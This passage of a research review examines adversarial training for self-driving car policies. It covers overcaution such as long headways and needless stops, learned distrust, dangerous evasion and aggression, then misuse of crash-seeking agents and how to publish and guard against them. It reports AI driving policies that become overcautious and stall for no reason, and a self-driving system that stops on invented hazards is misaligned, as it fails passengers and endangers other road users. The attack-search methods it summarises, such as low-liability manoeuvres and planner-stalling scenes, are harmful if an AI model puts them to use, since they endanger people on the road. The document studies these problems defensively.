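Without the penalty, the ego car dropped back to an average of 585 metres behind the car in front. At that distance, the adversary receives a reward of about 0.05 per step and cannot increase it. This policy never crashed in either test, so ranking these policies by crash rate alone would put it first.

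The penalty stopped the car from keeping a huge headway, but training against one fixed adversary still didn't produce a usable policy. The car crashed 55 times in normal traffic and in nearly every drive against a new adversary. One possible reason is that the penalty compares the two policies only in situations that come up during training, and a single unchanging adversary produces few kinds of situation. The normal tests also included lead cars travelling at up to 40 metres per second, faster than any adversary could go.

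Once the adversary could learn too, normal driving recovered. Adding more adversaries then cut crashes from 1,150 to 78, about 90% fewer than the original policy had. Results got worse again with 50 adversaries, possibly because the total number of training drives stayed at 2,500, which left the policy little practice against each one.

The penalty probably fixed the overcaution, and the variety of adversaries probably made the policy robust. But every run with several adversaries also used the penalty, so we can't tell whether variety alone would have been enough. The experiment is also very simple, since no car can cut in and no third car can fill a half-kilometre gap.

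### When the car is rewarded for progress

A driving policy rewarded for progress can still become overcautious. Nie and colleagues trained policies with such a reward on 300 Waymo scenes and tested them on 70. These are the results in normal traffic. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, so a high value means rough driving.

| Traffic during training | Average speed | Crash rate | Route completion | Average jerk |
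|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 9.03 m/s | 23% | 72% | 27.5 |
| CAT | 7.21 m/s | 18% | 67% | 28.2 |
| Hand-written adversary | 6.00 m/s | 13% | 63% | 28.2 |
| SAGE | 9.27 m/s | 16% | 77% | 25.0 |

The policy trained with SAGE averaged 9.27 metres per second and the one trained with CAT averaged 7.21, mostly because training with CAT slowed the policy down. A policy trained on log replay, without adversaries, averaged 9.03. Training with SAGE raised that speed by less than 3%, while training with CAT lowered it by 20% and training with the hand-written adversary lowered it by 34%.

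The slow policies also look safer than they are, because they cover less road and so have fewer chances to crash. Dividing the crash rate by route completion gives roughly 0.32 crashes per full route for log replay, 0.27 for CAT, and 0.21 for both the hand-written adversary and SAGE. After this adjustment, the policy trained against the hand-written adversary is no longer safer than SAGE's, but it is still safer than the one trained on log replay.

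CAT doesn't always have this effect. It barely reduced route completion in Zhang and Li's experiment or in Mei and colleagues', so the lost speed may depend on details of this particular set-up.

Nie and colleagues claim that their training improves normal driving. Their figures suggest it does, and ADV-0's policies also completed more of their routes in normal traffic than policies trained on log replay. However, the seven-percentage-point fall in the crash rate amounts to only about five of the 70 test scenes. The log-replay policy also crashed in almost a quarter of normal drives, so it still had a lot to learn about ordinary driving.

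### Studies that found a higher price

Two other papers are more pessimistic. Ma and colleagues argue that a controller designed for the worst case will be too cautious. They tested their policies on a simulated car with slower steering, then on cars with different axle positions. Most of the adversarially trained policies had both lower rewards and more failures than a policy trained without an adversary.

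One combination of two techniques did better. The first gave the adversary a bonus for staying below the maximum disturbance, so a weak ego car faced weak attacks at first. The second trained each side against the other's average past behaviour, so neither could specialise in beating the latest opponent. The resulting policy never left the road in the tests with an adversary, and it lost only a little reward when the car's dynamics changed. Since the road had no other vehicles, the experiment can show that a policy became overcautious in general, but not how it would treat other drivers.

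Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2023) blame deliberate attackers more directly in *Zero-shot Transfer Learning of Driving Policy via Socially Adversarial Traffic Flow*. They argue that in dense traffic several attackers overwhelm the ego car, and that the attackers stop driving like normal road users, so the policy doesn't learn to deal with normal road users.

Their own adversary interferes much less. Every simulated car has an angle that sets how much weight it gives to other cars' rewards, from 0° (only its own reward counts) to 90° (only the others' rewards count). The cars share their angles and drive accordingly. The adversary can only give the surrounding cars a false angle for the ego car, so a neighbour might expect it to yield when it won't. The neighbours' driving policies stay frozen, which keeps their behaviour within normal limits.

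For comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained another policy among deliberate attackers, using a method called FailMaker. The original version had one or two attackers, but they extended it to all the surrounding cars and varied how hostile each one was, so about half were rewarded for harming the ego car. At a bottleneck, a policy trained in cooperative traffic got through in 91.2% of drives, compared with 85.2% with false angles and 2.4% among FailMaker's cars.

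They then tested six policies in four kinds of ordinary simulated traffic, with 8,000 drives per policy in each of four road layouts. The policy trained with false angles had the highest success rate in every layout, and the one trained among FailMaker's attackers transferred worst. Success meant getting through before time ran out, so a low success rate could mean that a policy was too timid or too reckless. The result is good evidence against training in a crowd of attackers, but it provides little evidence about training against a single attacker.

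### What differs between the studies

| Adversary in training | Strength of the attacks | What keeps the ego car moving | Ordinary driving afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed lead car (ARC) | Limited speed and braking | Nothing | 21-second headway |
| 25 learning lead cars (ARC) | Limited speed and braking | Penalty for departing from the original policy | Same headway as before |
| Disturbed steering and pedals, zero-sum | Almost always the maximum | Reward for speed | Often less efficient and less safe |
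| Crowd of attackers (FailMaker) | About half the cars hostile | Reward for speed | Worst of six policies |
| Neighbours with false information | Mild | Reward for speed | Best of six policies |
| One car chosen to collide (CAT, in SAGE's comparison) | No setting for strength | Reward for progress | 20% slower |
| One car (SAGE) | Rises during training | Reward for progress | 3% faster |

Ordinary driving suffered most where the attacks were strong from the start or the ego car had no reason to keep moving. SAGE's claim therefore conflicts less with the two pessimistic papers than it seems to, because SAGE began gently, raising the share of hostile drives from 10% to 90% over the first half of training and making the attacks more aggressive over time. But the studies also differ in their simulators, tasks and measures, so attack strength is only the most likely explanation. A useful experiment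 would keep the same attack generator and vary only the training schedule.

In the meantime, engineers can guard against overcaution with little effort by keeping a reward for progress, starting with rare and mild attacks, and penalising departures from the original policy. Given what happened with ARC's single fixed adversary, it would make sense to calculate that penalty in recorded normal traffic as well as in the hostile drives.

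### Why a timid car is not a safe one

Overcaution can affect safety as well as comfort. A slower car hits things less hard, but other people have to drive around it.

Suppose the ego car is travelling at 25 metres per second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared for one second because of a false alarm. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard until the speeds match. By then the gap has shrunk by 9 metres. A driver following 0.3 seconds behind, or 7.5 metres, would hit the ego car.

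Chu and colleagues found that people already follow automated cars closely, and drivers might take a while to learn to keep their distance from one that brakes for hazards that aren't there. Braking is dangerous when the driver behind has no reason to expect it. But careful driving doesn't have to cause rear-end crashes, as Waymo's low rate of them in Teoh and colleagues' comparison shows.

An overcautious car also holds up traffic. If every car kept ARC's 21-second headway, a motorway lane would carry about 170 cars an hour, compared with 1,800 at two seconds. If only one car kept it on a busy motorway, others would keep moving in ahead, and the car would drop back each time to restore the gap. Drivers stuck behind it would have to change lanes to get past, and some would do so badly.

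The third problem is that people learn how self-driving cars behave. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), Adam Millard-Ball used game theory to argue that pedestrians who know a cautious self-driving car will stop for them could step into the road with little fear, which would make the cars slow in busy cities.

The change could be sharp. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pedestrian values crossing first at 1 point and being hit at −1,000. Crossing first is worth the risk if the chance that the car fails to stop is below about 1 in 1,000. The pedestrian would therefore wait for human drivers if they fail to stop once in 100 times, but would walk out in front of a self-driving car that fails once in 10,000 times, as would everyone else who has noticed how reliably it stops. The same reasoning applies to drivers who want to cut in and to people who want to strand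 a car on purpose.

Adversarial training could create a feedback loop that makes cars increasingly timid. Other drivers cut in front of timid cars more often, so the fleet's recordings contain more cut-ins. Engineers then build adversaries that imitate those recordings, and the next policy trained against them becomes more timid. No study has followed a fleet through this loop. A developer could look for it by checking whether other drivers cut in more often per kilometre after a software update.

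A self-driving car can't completely stop people from exploiting it, because it can't credibly threaten to run somebody over. But it can make itself harder to exploit by leaving no more room than it needs, holding its position in the lane when that's safe, and moving off promptly when its turn comes at a junction.

### Reading ordinary drivers as hostile

A car can drive at a normal speed most of the time and still overreact to particular cues. It learned these reactions in hostile traffic, where they were appropriate, and carries them into ordinary traffic, where they are not.

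Suppose a neighbouring car drifts towards the lane line. In this invented example, 90% of hostile drivers do this before they attack, and 5% of ordinary drivers do it because they are looking at a phone or avoiding a pothole. The table compares 10,000 drivers on the road, one of whom is hostile, with 10,000 in training, half of whom are hostile.

| | On the road | In training |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile drivers | 1 | 5,000 |
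| Hostile drivers who drift | 0.9 | 4,500 |
| Ordinary drivers who drift | 500 | 250 |
| Chance that a drifting driver is hostile | 0.2% | 95% |

The cue is the same in both columns, and only the share of hostile drivers differs. Suppose braking hard always gives a return of 14 points, while carrying on gives 20 beside an ordinary driver and −96 beside a hostile one. Braking gains 110 points if the neighbour is hostile and loses 6 if not, so braking is the better choice when the chance of hostility is above 6/116, or about 5%. In training, the policy should therefore brake at every drift. If it does the same on the road, it will brake for more than 550 ordinary drivers for every hostile one.

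Half is a high share of hostile drivers, since most methods put one adversary among several ordinary cars. If 90% of drives contain one hostile car out of ten, then 9% of drivers are hostile, and a drifting car is hostile in 64% of cases. That is still far above the 5% at which braking becomes the better choice.

No experiment seems to have tested for learned distrust. The slow CAT-trained policy in Nie and colleagues' comparison might have had it, but its average speed doesn't show whether it distrusted nearby cars or drove slowly everywhere. Engineers could easily test for distrust directly by making one nearby car in recorded scenes drift slightly and return to its lane, then counting how often the policy brakes before and after adversarial training. If it brakes more often in those scenes after training but keeps its usual speed elsewhere, it has learned to distrust cars that drift.

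More realistic adversaries could make this habit worse. A policy can easily distinguish an adversary that spins on the spot from a normal car, but if the adversary drives normally until it attacks, the policy may learn to treat normal cars as threats too. This didn't seem to matter much in the SAGE experiment, where the adversaries scored better than CAT's on realism and the resulting policy was also faster.

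The most obvious remedy is to add harmless drifts to the training traffic. With the returns above, the policy stops braking at every drift once there are more than about 18 harmless drifts for each hostile one. That requires a lot of extra driving, but far less than matching the ratio of 550 to one found on the road.

Engineers can also give the policy more evidence about whether a driver is hostile. Suppose the drifting neighbour has already sped up once to stop the ego car from passing, which 50% of hostile drivers and 0.1% of ordinary drivers do. If the two cues are independent within each group, the chance of hostility on the road rises from 0.2% to 47%, and braking is justified. The policy needs a memory of the last half minute or so to use such a cue. A milder first response also helps. If easing off the accelerator loses only a tenth of a point and prevents most of the harm, it is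 worthwhile even when many of the drivers who trigger it are harmless.

### Evasive moves that endanger others

When the adversary cuts in, the ego car can brake or swerve into the next lane. Suppose braking has a return of 14, and swerving has a return of 19 because the car keeps its speed up. Swerving also forces a car in the next lane to brake so hard that, one time in ten, it collides with a vehicle other than the ego car. If the reward counts only the ego car's own crashes, swerving still has the higher return, and training will reinforce it.

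The published results contain little about unwanted driving habits. In Nie and colleagues' table, the CAT-trained policy's jerk in normal traffic was slightly higher than the log-replay policy's, but the difference is within the spread between training runs. SAGE's policy was smoother than either, so there's no sign that adversarial training made these policies rougher. But jerk measures how smooth the ride is for the ego car's passengers, and a smooth lane change can still force another car off the road. None of the studies counted crashes that the ego car caused between other vehicles.

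Log replay can't reveal crashes that the ego car causes among other cars, because replayed cars don't react. When the ego car swerves in front of a replayed car, that car either hits it, which the simulator counts, or continues along its recorded path. Either way, no pile-up forms behind it. Testing for this habit requires surrounding cars that react and can crash into each other.

Some indirect evidence suggests that certain adversaries could encourage abrupt control. Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, attacked policies by altering their outputs before they reached the controls. Policies that often used the most extreme actions available resisted the attacks better. If that holds for cars, an adversary that disturbs the steering might teach a policy to yank the wheel. But the tasks were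 simple, with a simulated robot that had to reach a goal and no hostile drivers. The paper also cites earlier work in which smooth policies were more resistant.

One remedy is to make other people's crashes count. Zhang and colleagues use this formula for the cars in their cooperative traffic:

$$R=\cos c\cdot R_{\text{own}}+\sin c\cdot R_{\text{others}}$$

Here $c$ is the angle described earlier, and $R_{\text{others}}$ is the average reward of the other cars. In the example, suppose the neighbour's return is 20 in an undisturbed drive and −96 in a crash, so that its average return with swerving is 8.4.

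| Ego car's choice | Own return | Neighbour's return | Combined, $c=0°$ | Combined, $c=45°$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 14 | 20 | 14 | 24.0 |
| Swerve | 19 | 8.4 | 19 | 19.4 |

The ego car swerves at 0° and brakes at 45°, with the switch at about 23°. Zhang and colleagues didn't use the formula for the driving policy they were training against the adversary, so how well it would work there is unknown. An engineer who tried it should leave the adversary's return out of the average, because otherwise the ego car would be rewarded for helping its attacker.

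A penalty for rough control is simpler but addresses only part of the problem. Ma and colleagues deducted up to 0.1 points per step for acceleration and up to 0.2 for steering. Such a penalty discourages needless swerves, but one that is too large will also discourage the emergency braking that adversarial training is supposed to teach.

### Aggression

A car trained with plain reinforcement learning can't learn aggressive habits by watching the drivers around it, though this is a common worry. Its policy changes only in response to its own returns, so when another car cuts in, it learns only how to handle being cut off.

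The driving policy can copy the adversary when a team adds imitation to its training. If the training data include recordings of simulated traffic, and nobody has removed the adversary's drives, the policy will imitate those too. Less obviously, a team that rewards its car for driving like a model of human traffic might mistakenly use a copy of the model that ADV-0 had adjusted, and so reward hostile driving. Teams can avoid both problems by labeling every drive with who was driving and keeping the original traffic model frozen.

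Hostile traffic can also make aggression profitable. Suppose an adversary in the next lane cuts in and brakes whenever the ego car leaves enough room. The ego car can leave a large gap to the car in front, or close up so that nobody fits in. These invented figures assume that it handles every cut-in safely and that following closely leads to a crash in 2% of drives:

| | Hostile traffic | Normal traffic |
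|---|---|---|
| Share of drives with a cut-in if the gap is large | 80% | 5% |
| Average return with a large gap | 15.2 | 19.7 |
| Average return when following closely | 17.7 | 17.7 |

Following closely earns a higher average return than leaving a large gap in hostile traffic, but not in normal traffic. A policy that learned mainly from this adversary would learn to tailgate, which is the most common complaint in the AAA Foundation's survey. A second adversary could correct this by driving in front and sometimes braking hard. If it raised the crash rate for close following from 2% to 10%, the average return for close following would fall to 8.4, and leaving a large gap would have the higher return in hostile traffic too. This is another reason to train against a pool of varied adversaries.

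Nobody appears to have measured whether adversarial training makes a car more likely to tailgate, block or cut in. In ARC, the policy's shortest headway in normal traffic fell from 1.74 seconds to 1.55 after training against one learning adversary, but it was 1.74 with five or more. This is weak evidence because the change is small and closing the gap in that experiment could never keep another car out. SAGE's policy drove 3% faster than the log-replay policy, but it also crashed less, so its higher speed isn't evidence of aggression.

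To discourage the habit, engineers can deduct points when the ego car forces another vehicle to brake hard. Too large a deduction could replace aggression with the timidity described above, so that the car never merges into a busy lane. A sensible target would be how often human drivers in the same place make others brake.

### Measures to log

Each measure below needs to be compared with how the same policy drove in the same scenes before adversarial training. The surrounding cars should react to the ego car. The thresholds are illustrative.

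| Measure in normal traffic | Habit it can reveal | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed and route completion | Overcaution | Either falls while the crash rate improves |
| Headway, and the gaps the car accepts at junctions | Overcaution or aggression | The distribution shifts in either direction |
| Braking harder than 3 m/s² with no vehicle on a collision course | Distrust | More events per 1,000 km |
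| Braking when a neighbour drifts and returns to its lane | Distrust | A higher share than before training |
| Hardest braking by any other vehicle within 5 seconds of an ego-car manoeuvre | Dangerous evasion or aggression | More cases above 4 m/s² |
| Crashes between other vehicles near the ego car | Dangerous evasion | Any increase |
| Lane changes by the ego car into gaps shorter than one second | Aggression | A higher share of lane changes |
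| Cut-ins by other drivers per 1,000 km (real roads only) | Exploitation of a timid car | A rise after a software update |

The log should contain the whole distribution of headways, because an average can hide a change. A policy that keeps a one-second headway half the time and a three-second headway the other half has the same average as one that always keeps two seconds.

Detecting rare habits also takes many normal drives. The nervous policy from the weighting example braked for no reason once in 2,000 uneventful drives, so a test of 100 drives has only a 5% chance of catching the habit. Engineers would need about 6,000 drives for a 95% chance.

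## Misuse of crash-seeking agents

Training can accidentally produce bad driving habits, but the adversary can also do harm directly if someone uses it to attack real cars or if it ends up controlling one. The table lists four ways this could happen. "Weights" are a neural network's learned parameters.

| Misuse | What it would take | What the agent adds to a person with a car |
|---|---|---|
| Searching a known driving system for manoeuvres that make it crash or stall | The system's software or a good imitation, a simulator, and someone to carry out the manoeuvre | Weaknesses that a person would be unlikely to find by trial and error |
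| Staging crashes for money | The same, plus a believable insurance claim | At most, a more dependable way to get hit |
| Installing a crash-seeking policy in a real vehicle | A car that a computer can steer, suitable sensors, and access to the controls | Nobody has to sit in the attacking car |
| Letting an adversary's weights reach a product by mistake | A mix-up between two files | A danger that nobody intended, possibly in many cars at once |

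**Searching for weaknesses** is the most serious of these because of its scale. *D4+* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an aggressive driver who discovers that an abrupt cut-in makes an automated car crash. Others could then use the same tactic worldwide against cars that run the same software.

Fraudsters already carry out **staged crashes** such as the "swoop and squat" without an agent. They want a gentle collision with their own car, whereas most security research is about manoeuvres that keep the attacker out of the crash. Self-driving cars are also riskier targets for fraudsters because their cameras could record what happened.

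**Installing an adversary** in a vehicle would be difficult. CAT and ADV-0 produce a path lasting a few seconds for one recorded scene, so they couldn't drive a car across town. A reinforcement-learning adversary can react to traffic, but in simulation it often receives the exact positions of other vehicles, which a real car has to estimate. *Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology* (2025) lists several ways to get malicious code into a car, including software updates, reprogrammed control units and insiders at the manufacturer. But anyone with that access could do serious damage with much simpler code.

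**A mix-up** is most likely when the adversary and the product have the same software interface. Doreste and colleagues' adversary started as a copy of the ego car's policy, with the same inputs and outputs, so a car that used that policy would presumably load the adversary without an error message. ADV-0's adjusted traffic model could cause a subtler problem. A car that used it to predict what other drivers will do would predict attacks everywhere and might drive very timidly.

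### The argument for concern

The worry about deliberate searches rests on three premises:

1. Weaknesses found in simulation also exist in real cars.
2. Attackers can obtain the target's software, or imitate it closely enough.
3. The attack leaves the target car looking at fault, so the attacker can repeat it.

If all three are true, one person with a desktop computer could find a manoeuvre that works on thousands of cars and use it with little risk of punishment. If either of the first two is false, the search produces nothing usable. If only the third is false, the attack still works, but the attacker is as likely to be arrested as any other hostile driver.

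### Manoeuvres that make other cars crash

Many of the adversaries described so far don't mind wrecking their own car. A person who wants to escape injury and blame has a second goal, which Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues write into the search. Their simulated adversary drives at the head of a line of cars that use adaptive cruise control. It looks for a sequence of pedal inputs that satisfies

$$\psi \;=\; \Big(F\bigvee_{i=1}^{N-1}\neg\varphi_i\Big)\;\wedge\; G\,\varphi_0$$

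The adversary is car 0, the cars behind it are numbered 1 to $N$, and $\varphi_i$ means that the gap between car $i$ and the next one is larger than a set safe distance. $F$ means "at some point", $G$ means "always", $\neg$ means "not", $\bigvee$ means "for at least one of these cars" and $\wedge$ means "and". The formula is satisfied when at least two of the other cars come too close to each other at some point and the adversary always keeps a safe distance. The search scores each simulated drive by how close it came to satisfying the formula, then uses the scores to choose what to try next.

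*Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles* (Song, Ozmen and colleagues, 2023) used a tool called ACERO to search for a wider range of manoeuvres. In the CARLA simulator, the ego car ran one of two open-source systems, either openpilot, which assists a human driver, or Autoware, which is designed to drive by itself. At each step, ACERO tries several commands for the adversary, rewinding the simulation after each one. It keeps the command that brings the ego car closest to breaking a safety rule. It rejects commands that would make the adversary touch another vehicle, break the speed limit, drive on the wrong side of the road or brake very hard.

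Each row of the table covers 1,000 simulated tests, half of them with extra traffic and varied weather.

| Safety rule for the ego car | System | Tests in which it broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the car ahead safely | openpilot | 11.8% |
| Stay in lane | openpilot | 10.1% |
| Respond to cut-ins | Autoware | 5.7% |
| Respond to pedestrians, cyclists and animals | Autoware | 2.9% |
| Respond to oncoming vehicles | Autoware | 2.2% |
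| Respond to stationary obstacles | Autoware | 1.4% |
| Keep out of forbidden areas | Autoware | 0% |

Overall, the ego car broke a rule in 341 of 7,000 tests, or 4.9%, and hit something in about 250 of them. The two systems faced different rules, so the table doesn't show which is safer.

The adversary was much less effective when it had to avoid blame. With the restrictions on and no other traffic, its success rate for the car-following and cut-in rules was about 8%. When Song and colleagues switched off the restrictions and tested those two rules again, the adversary crashed into the ego car in at least 24% of tests.

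Guidance helped the search less than one might expect. An adversary that chose permitted commands without guidance succeeded in 16 of 700 tests, or 2.3% (the paper's figure of 1.4% doesn't match its own count). A careful driver near an automated car may therefore cause some of these failures by accident.

A learned agent isn't clearly better than simpler searches either. In *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026) trained an adversary to make other simulated cars crash while staying safe itself, and compared it with cross-entropy search, which repeatedly samples manoeuvres and concentrates on the most successful kind. The other cars used adaptive cruise control and a standard lane-changing rule.

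| Setting | Method | Successes per 1,000 samples | Seconds per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single lane | Reinforcement learning | 104 | 7.3 |
| Single lane | Cross-entropy search | 528 | 3.6 |
| Several lanes | Reinforcement learning | 155 | 7.2 |
| Several lanes | Cross-entropy search | 118 | 2.2 |

Reinforcement learning found more crashes per sample than cross-entropy search on the multi-lane road. But if each sample is one simulation, it found about 77 crashes an hour, compared with about 193 for cross-entropy search. Withholding trained adversaries would therefore not stop an attacker who could run a simpler search. The targets were much simpler than a real self-driving system, so these rates don't indicate how vulnerable a robotaxi is.

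### Making a cautious car stop

An attacker can also disable a self-driving service without causing a crash. The planner is the part of the software that decides whether to go, stop or change lane. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for situations in which the planner gives up for no good reason. This overcaution comes from the planner's design, not from training against hostile traffic.

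Wan and colleagues' tool, PlanFuzz, distinguishes needless stops from sensible ones using rules they wrote to describe harmless surroundings, such as objects that leave the lane completely clear. If everything in the scene obeys the rules and the planner still stops, the tool has found a fault. To find such scenes, PlanFuzz makes small changes to the position and movement of objects, keeps the changes that bring the planner's code closer to stopping, and repeats the process.

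Wan and colleagues tested three planners from two open-source systems, Apollo and Autoware, and found nine previously unknown weaknesses. Seven could stop the car permanently, one could otherwise keep it from reaching its destination, and one could cause an emergency stop. Their tool, PlanFuzz, took 46 seconds on average to find a weakness when it started from a scene known to lead to one. A general-purpose testing tool found none of the nine in 24 hours.

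The researchers also simulated attacks on three of the weaknesses with all of the car's software running, and all three worked. The paper doesn't give a success rate comparable to ACERO's, because the researchers wanted to find distinct faults rather than estimate how often an attack works.

Only one of the nine looked like an ordinary programming error. The other eight came from overly cautious safety margins or guesses about other people's intentions. These are hard to fix because a smaller margin may cause a real collision elsewhere. Wan and colleagues suggest margins that adjust to the car's speed but leave the design to future work.

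### Do the weaknesses carry over to real cars?

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) is one of the few studies that directly compare simulated failures with a real car's behavior. It simulated 1,294 versions of a scene in which a self-driving car turns right while a pedestrian hesitates in the road, and the car came too close to the pedestrian in 2% of them. The researchers then repeated seven versions on a test track, using a dummy as the pedestrian.

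| Result in simulation | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (2 versions) | 8 | 5, including one collision |
| Safe (5 versions) | 15 | 1 |

The simulator identified dangerous situations well but didn't predict their details well. In five track runs of one version, the closest distance between the car and the dummy ranged from about 3 to 14 metres. The simulator is accurate enough for an engineer looking for faults, but an attacker whose manoeuvre depends on precise timing would have more trouble. The movements of an attacking car may also be harder to reproduce than those of a pedestrian dummy on a fixed track.

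Song and colleagues' own checks suggest the same, though only in simulation. When they replayed one attack from each group of similar attacks in 14 kinds of weather, the attacks worked 37% of the time against openpilot and 23% against Autoware. When they added errors of up to 5% to the adversary's commands, like those a human driver might make, about a quarter of the replays worked.

A success rate of one in four isn't very reassuring if the attacker can keep trying, because ten independent attempts would succeed at least once 94% of the time. But that rate is an average over attacks that may differ widely in reliability. Ten close encounters with the same vehicle would also leave an obvious pattern in a fleet's recordings.

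There are other reasons to expect fewer crashes on the road than in simulation. The simulated cars had no automatic emergency braking, which Song and colleagues acknowledge might have prevented some of the collisions. In 23 of the 28 groups of attacks, the ego car's view was blocked or it misinterpreted the scene. Extra sensors would help with the blocked views, so robotaxis with sensors covering every direction are probably less vulnerable than a car that relies on a front camera.

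The evidence for needless stops is stronger. Wan and colleagues drove a sensor-equipped car past a real arrangement of objects and fed the recordings to one of the planners, which decided to stop in every frame. A human was driving for safety reasons, so the test confirms the planner's decision but not how the whole car would have behaved. Still, stationary objects don't require split-second timing, which is one of the main obstacles to repeating a simulated attack in the real world.

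### Can attackers get the software?

Anyone can download the code for openpilot, Autoware and Apollo, and a search doesn't need special hardware. ACERO ran on desktop computers with consumer graphics cards and took an average of four minutes per search against openpilot and nine against Autoware. At the success rates above, that is roughly 40 minutes of computing per broken safety rule for openpilot and six hours for Autoware.

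Robotaxi companies generally keep their software private. Song and colleagues assume that the attacker knows which software the target runs, and PlanFuzz needs the source code, so neither result shows that an outsider could do the same to a commercial fleet. An attacker would have to steal the software, or build an imitation and hope that it has the same weaknesses as the original.

The evidence is mixed on whether failures found in an imitation of a driving system would transfer to the real one. In *Challenger*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) generated realistic videos of hostile driving to test several driving models, and found that failures often transferred from one model to another. However, they tested the models on one public dataset, and research models may resemble each other more than an imitation would resemble a commercial system. Song and colleagues found no manoeuvre that crashed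 both of their systems, but this isn't a fair test of transfer because the systems faced different safety rules.

Attackers could also experiment on robotaxis in the street. This requires no software, but it is slow and happens in view of the car's cameras, and a software update may remove a weakness before they finish.

### Who looks at fault?

Song and colleagues restricted the adversary so that its driving would look innocent. In a single incident, a bystander might well blame the automated car, especially if it hit a third vehicle while the adversary drove away untouched.

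Attacks in which the car obeys speed limits and keeps to the correct side of the road have been called "low liability", but following those rules doesn't make a deliberate attack legal. Courts can consider intent, and the attacker may have left evidence of it on the computer used to search for the attack. A fleet operator can also check whether the same vehicle was present at several incidents. An attacker could therefore plausibly avoid liability for one attack, but is much less likely to avoid it for a series.

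The concern about misuse is strongest for needless stops, because a person can place an object by the road and leave before a car reaches it. The car then appears to have stopped for no reason, and its recording may not show a suspect.

The argument for concern is more convincing for agents that stall self-driving cars than for agents that make them crash. But stalling is also where an agent adds least to what people can already do. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. An agent would be more useful to someone who wanted to stop many cars without anyone noticing that it was deliberate.

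### Has anyone done it?

There is no well-known case of anyone using a crash-seeking agent to attack a car on a public road. The people who harassed robotaxis in the incidents described earlier did not use one. Song and colleagues cite a video in which a passing car causes a Tesla on Autopilot to steer off the road until the Tesla's driver intervenes, but they describe the manoeuvre as non-malicious.

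The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because the search happens on a private computer and a successful attack could look like ordinary bad driving or a software fault. But hostile drivers already have simpler methods, so it's unclear why many would bother with a simulator.

### Publishing the methods or holding them back

Researchers who publish openly can argue that developers need to reproduce a failure to fix it. One of ACERO's attacks worked because of a badly chosen setting, and after Song and colleagues changed it, the same manoeuvre no longer caused a crash. Publication also lets regulators and smaller companies test cars without relying on the manufacturer's word. Secrecy does little to stop an attacker who can run a standard search against open-source software.

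The case for withholding attack details is strongest when a weakness has no quick fix, as with most of those PlanFuzz found. Developers may need months to redesign a safety margin, and attackers could use published instructions in the meantime. Such instructions also help people who could never have found the weakness themselves, who greatly outnumber those who could.

Most authors discuss misuse only briefly. Liu and colleagues, who created Adv-BMT, mention the risk of "unrealistic or malicious simulations" and reply that they designed the method for closed simulation environments. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* acknowledges that its method might also be used for harm, but emphasises that its setting is defensive and limited to simulation. These replies describe the authors' intentions, which don't restrict how other people use the methods.

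*World Models as Adversaries* (2026) names two risks, misuse and false confidence in a tested car. Its safeguards are to check that the adversary's behaviour is feasible and realistic, and to report the strength of the attacks separately from how well the planner drives. These are good remedies for false confidence, but the realism checks may make misuse easier, because they filter out manoeuvres that a real car can't perform and an attacker couldn't use. Chang and colleagues' three-page paper doesn't discuss misuse.

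*SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on the sensors of self-driving cars and other robots, provides proof-of-concept code and other materials for reproducing its analysis, but leaves out hardware configurations, step-by-step instructions and any code that would make physical attacks easier. Ortiz Barbosa et al. and Wan et al. published their code, and Xu et al. also released their model and dataset.

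A reasonable rule is to publish the method and the overall success rates, but withhold the exact manoeuvres until the developer has had time to respond. In other areas of software security, researchers often allow about 90 days. A planner that needs redesigning may justify a longer delay, but an open-ended delay would remove much of the pressure on the developer to fix the planner.

### Safeguards

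**Disclosure to developers.** Song and colleagues reported their findings to the developers of openpilot and Autoware. They also sent a technical report to 11 self-driving companies, three industry organisations and two policymaking bodies, including NHTSA. Telling other companies makes sense because different systems can have similar faults, even if the same manoeuvre doesn't defeat them all.

**Access limits.** An adversary trained against a company's current software is more sensitive than a general method, because it contains information about that software's weaknesses. The company can restrict who copies the adversary's weights and record who does. Outside researchers could submit a driving policy to a testing service and get back only that policy's failures. These limits wouldn't restrict attackers who already have open-source tools.

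**Separating adversaries from products.** Developers can store an adversary's weights separately from the driving policy's and in a different format. They can also make the adversary require an input that no production car supplies, such as the identity of its target, so that it can't run in one. Cars should accept only files with a valid digital signature, and the company should test each file in normal traffic before signing it. Even an adversary that crashed in only 5% of normal drives would have a more than 99% chance of crashing at least once in a 100-drive test.

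**Incident recording.** To recognise an attack, investigators need to know how nearby vehicles moved, what the planner decided and which software version was running. UN Regulation No. 157 requires automated lane-keeping systems to record events such as activation, emergency manoeuvres and collisions, but these entries don't describe the movements of surrounding traffic. Operators would have to save sensor data too, and should do so after long unexplained stops as well as crashes. Since the recordings also show people not involved in the incident, operators need to limit who can view the recordings and how long to keep them.

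**Criminal law.** Deliberately causing a crash is a crime almost everywhere, whether or not the attacker's car touches another. California's penal code specifically bans causing a collision to make a fraudulent insurance claim. In England and Wales, the Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it an offence to intentionally put something on a road or interfere with a vehicle when the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person. Installing hostile software in someone else's car would probably also break computer-misuse laws, such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Searching for weaknesses on one's own computer is generally much less restricted, and banning it would affect legitimate testing first.

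UN Regulation No. 155 requires manufacturers to manage cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life, and No. 156 requires them to protect software updates. The European Union applies both, while NHTSA's US cybersecurity guidance is voluntary. These rules are relevant when someone installs an adversarial agent in a car or tampers with an update. They fit less well when the attacker only drives near the target car, because nobody has broken into its electronics. Protection against that kind of attack depends mainly on safe-driving requirements, such as the collision-avoidance duties in Regulation No. 157.
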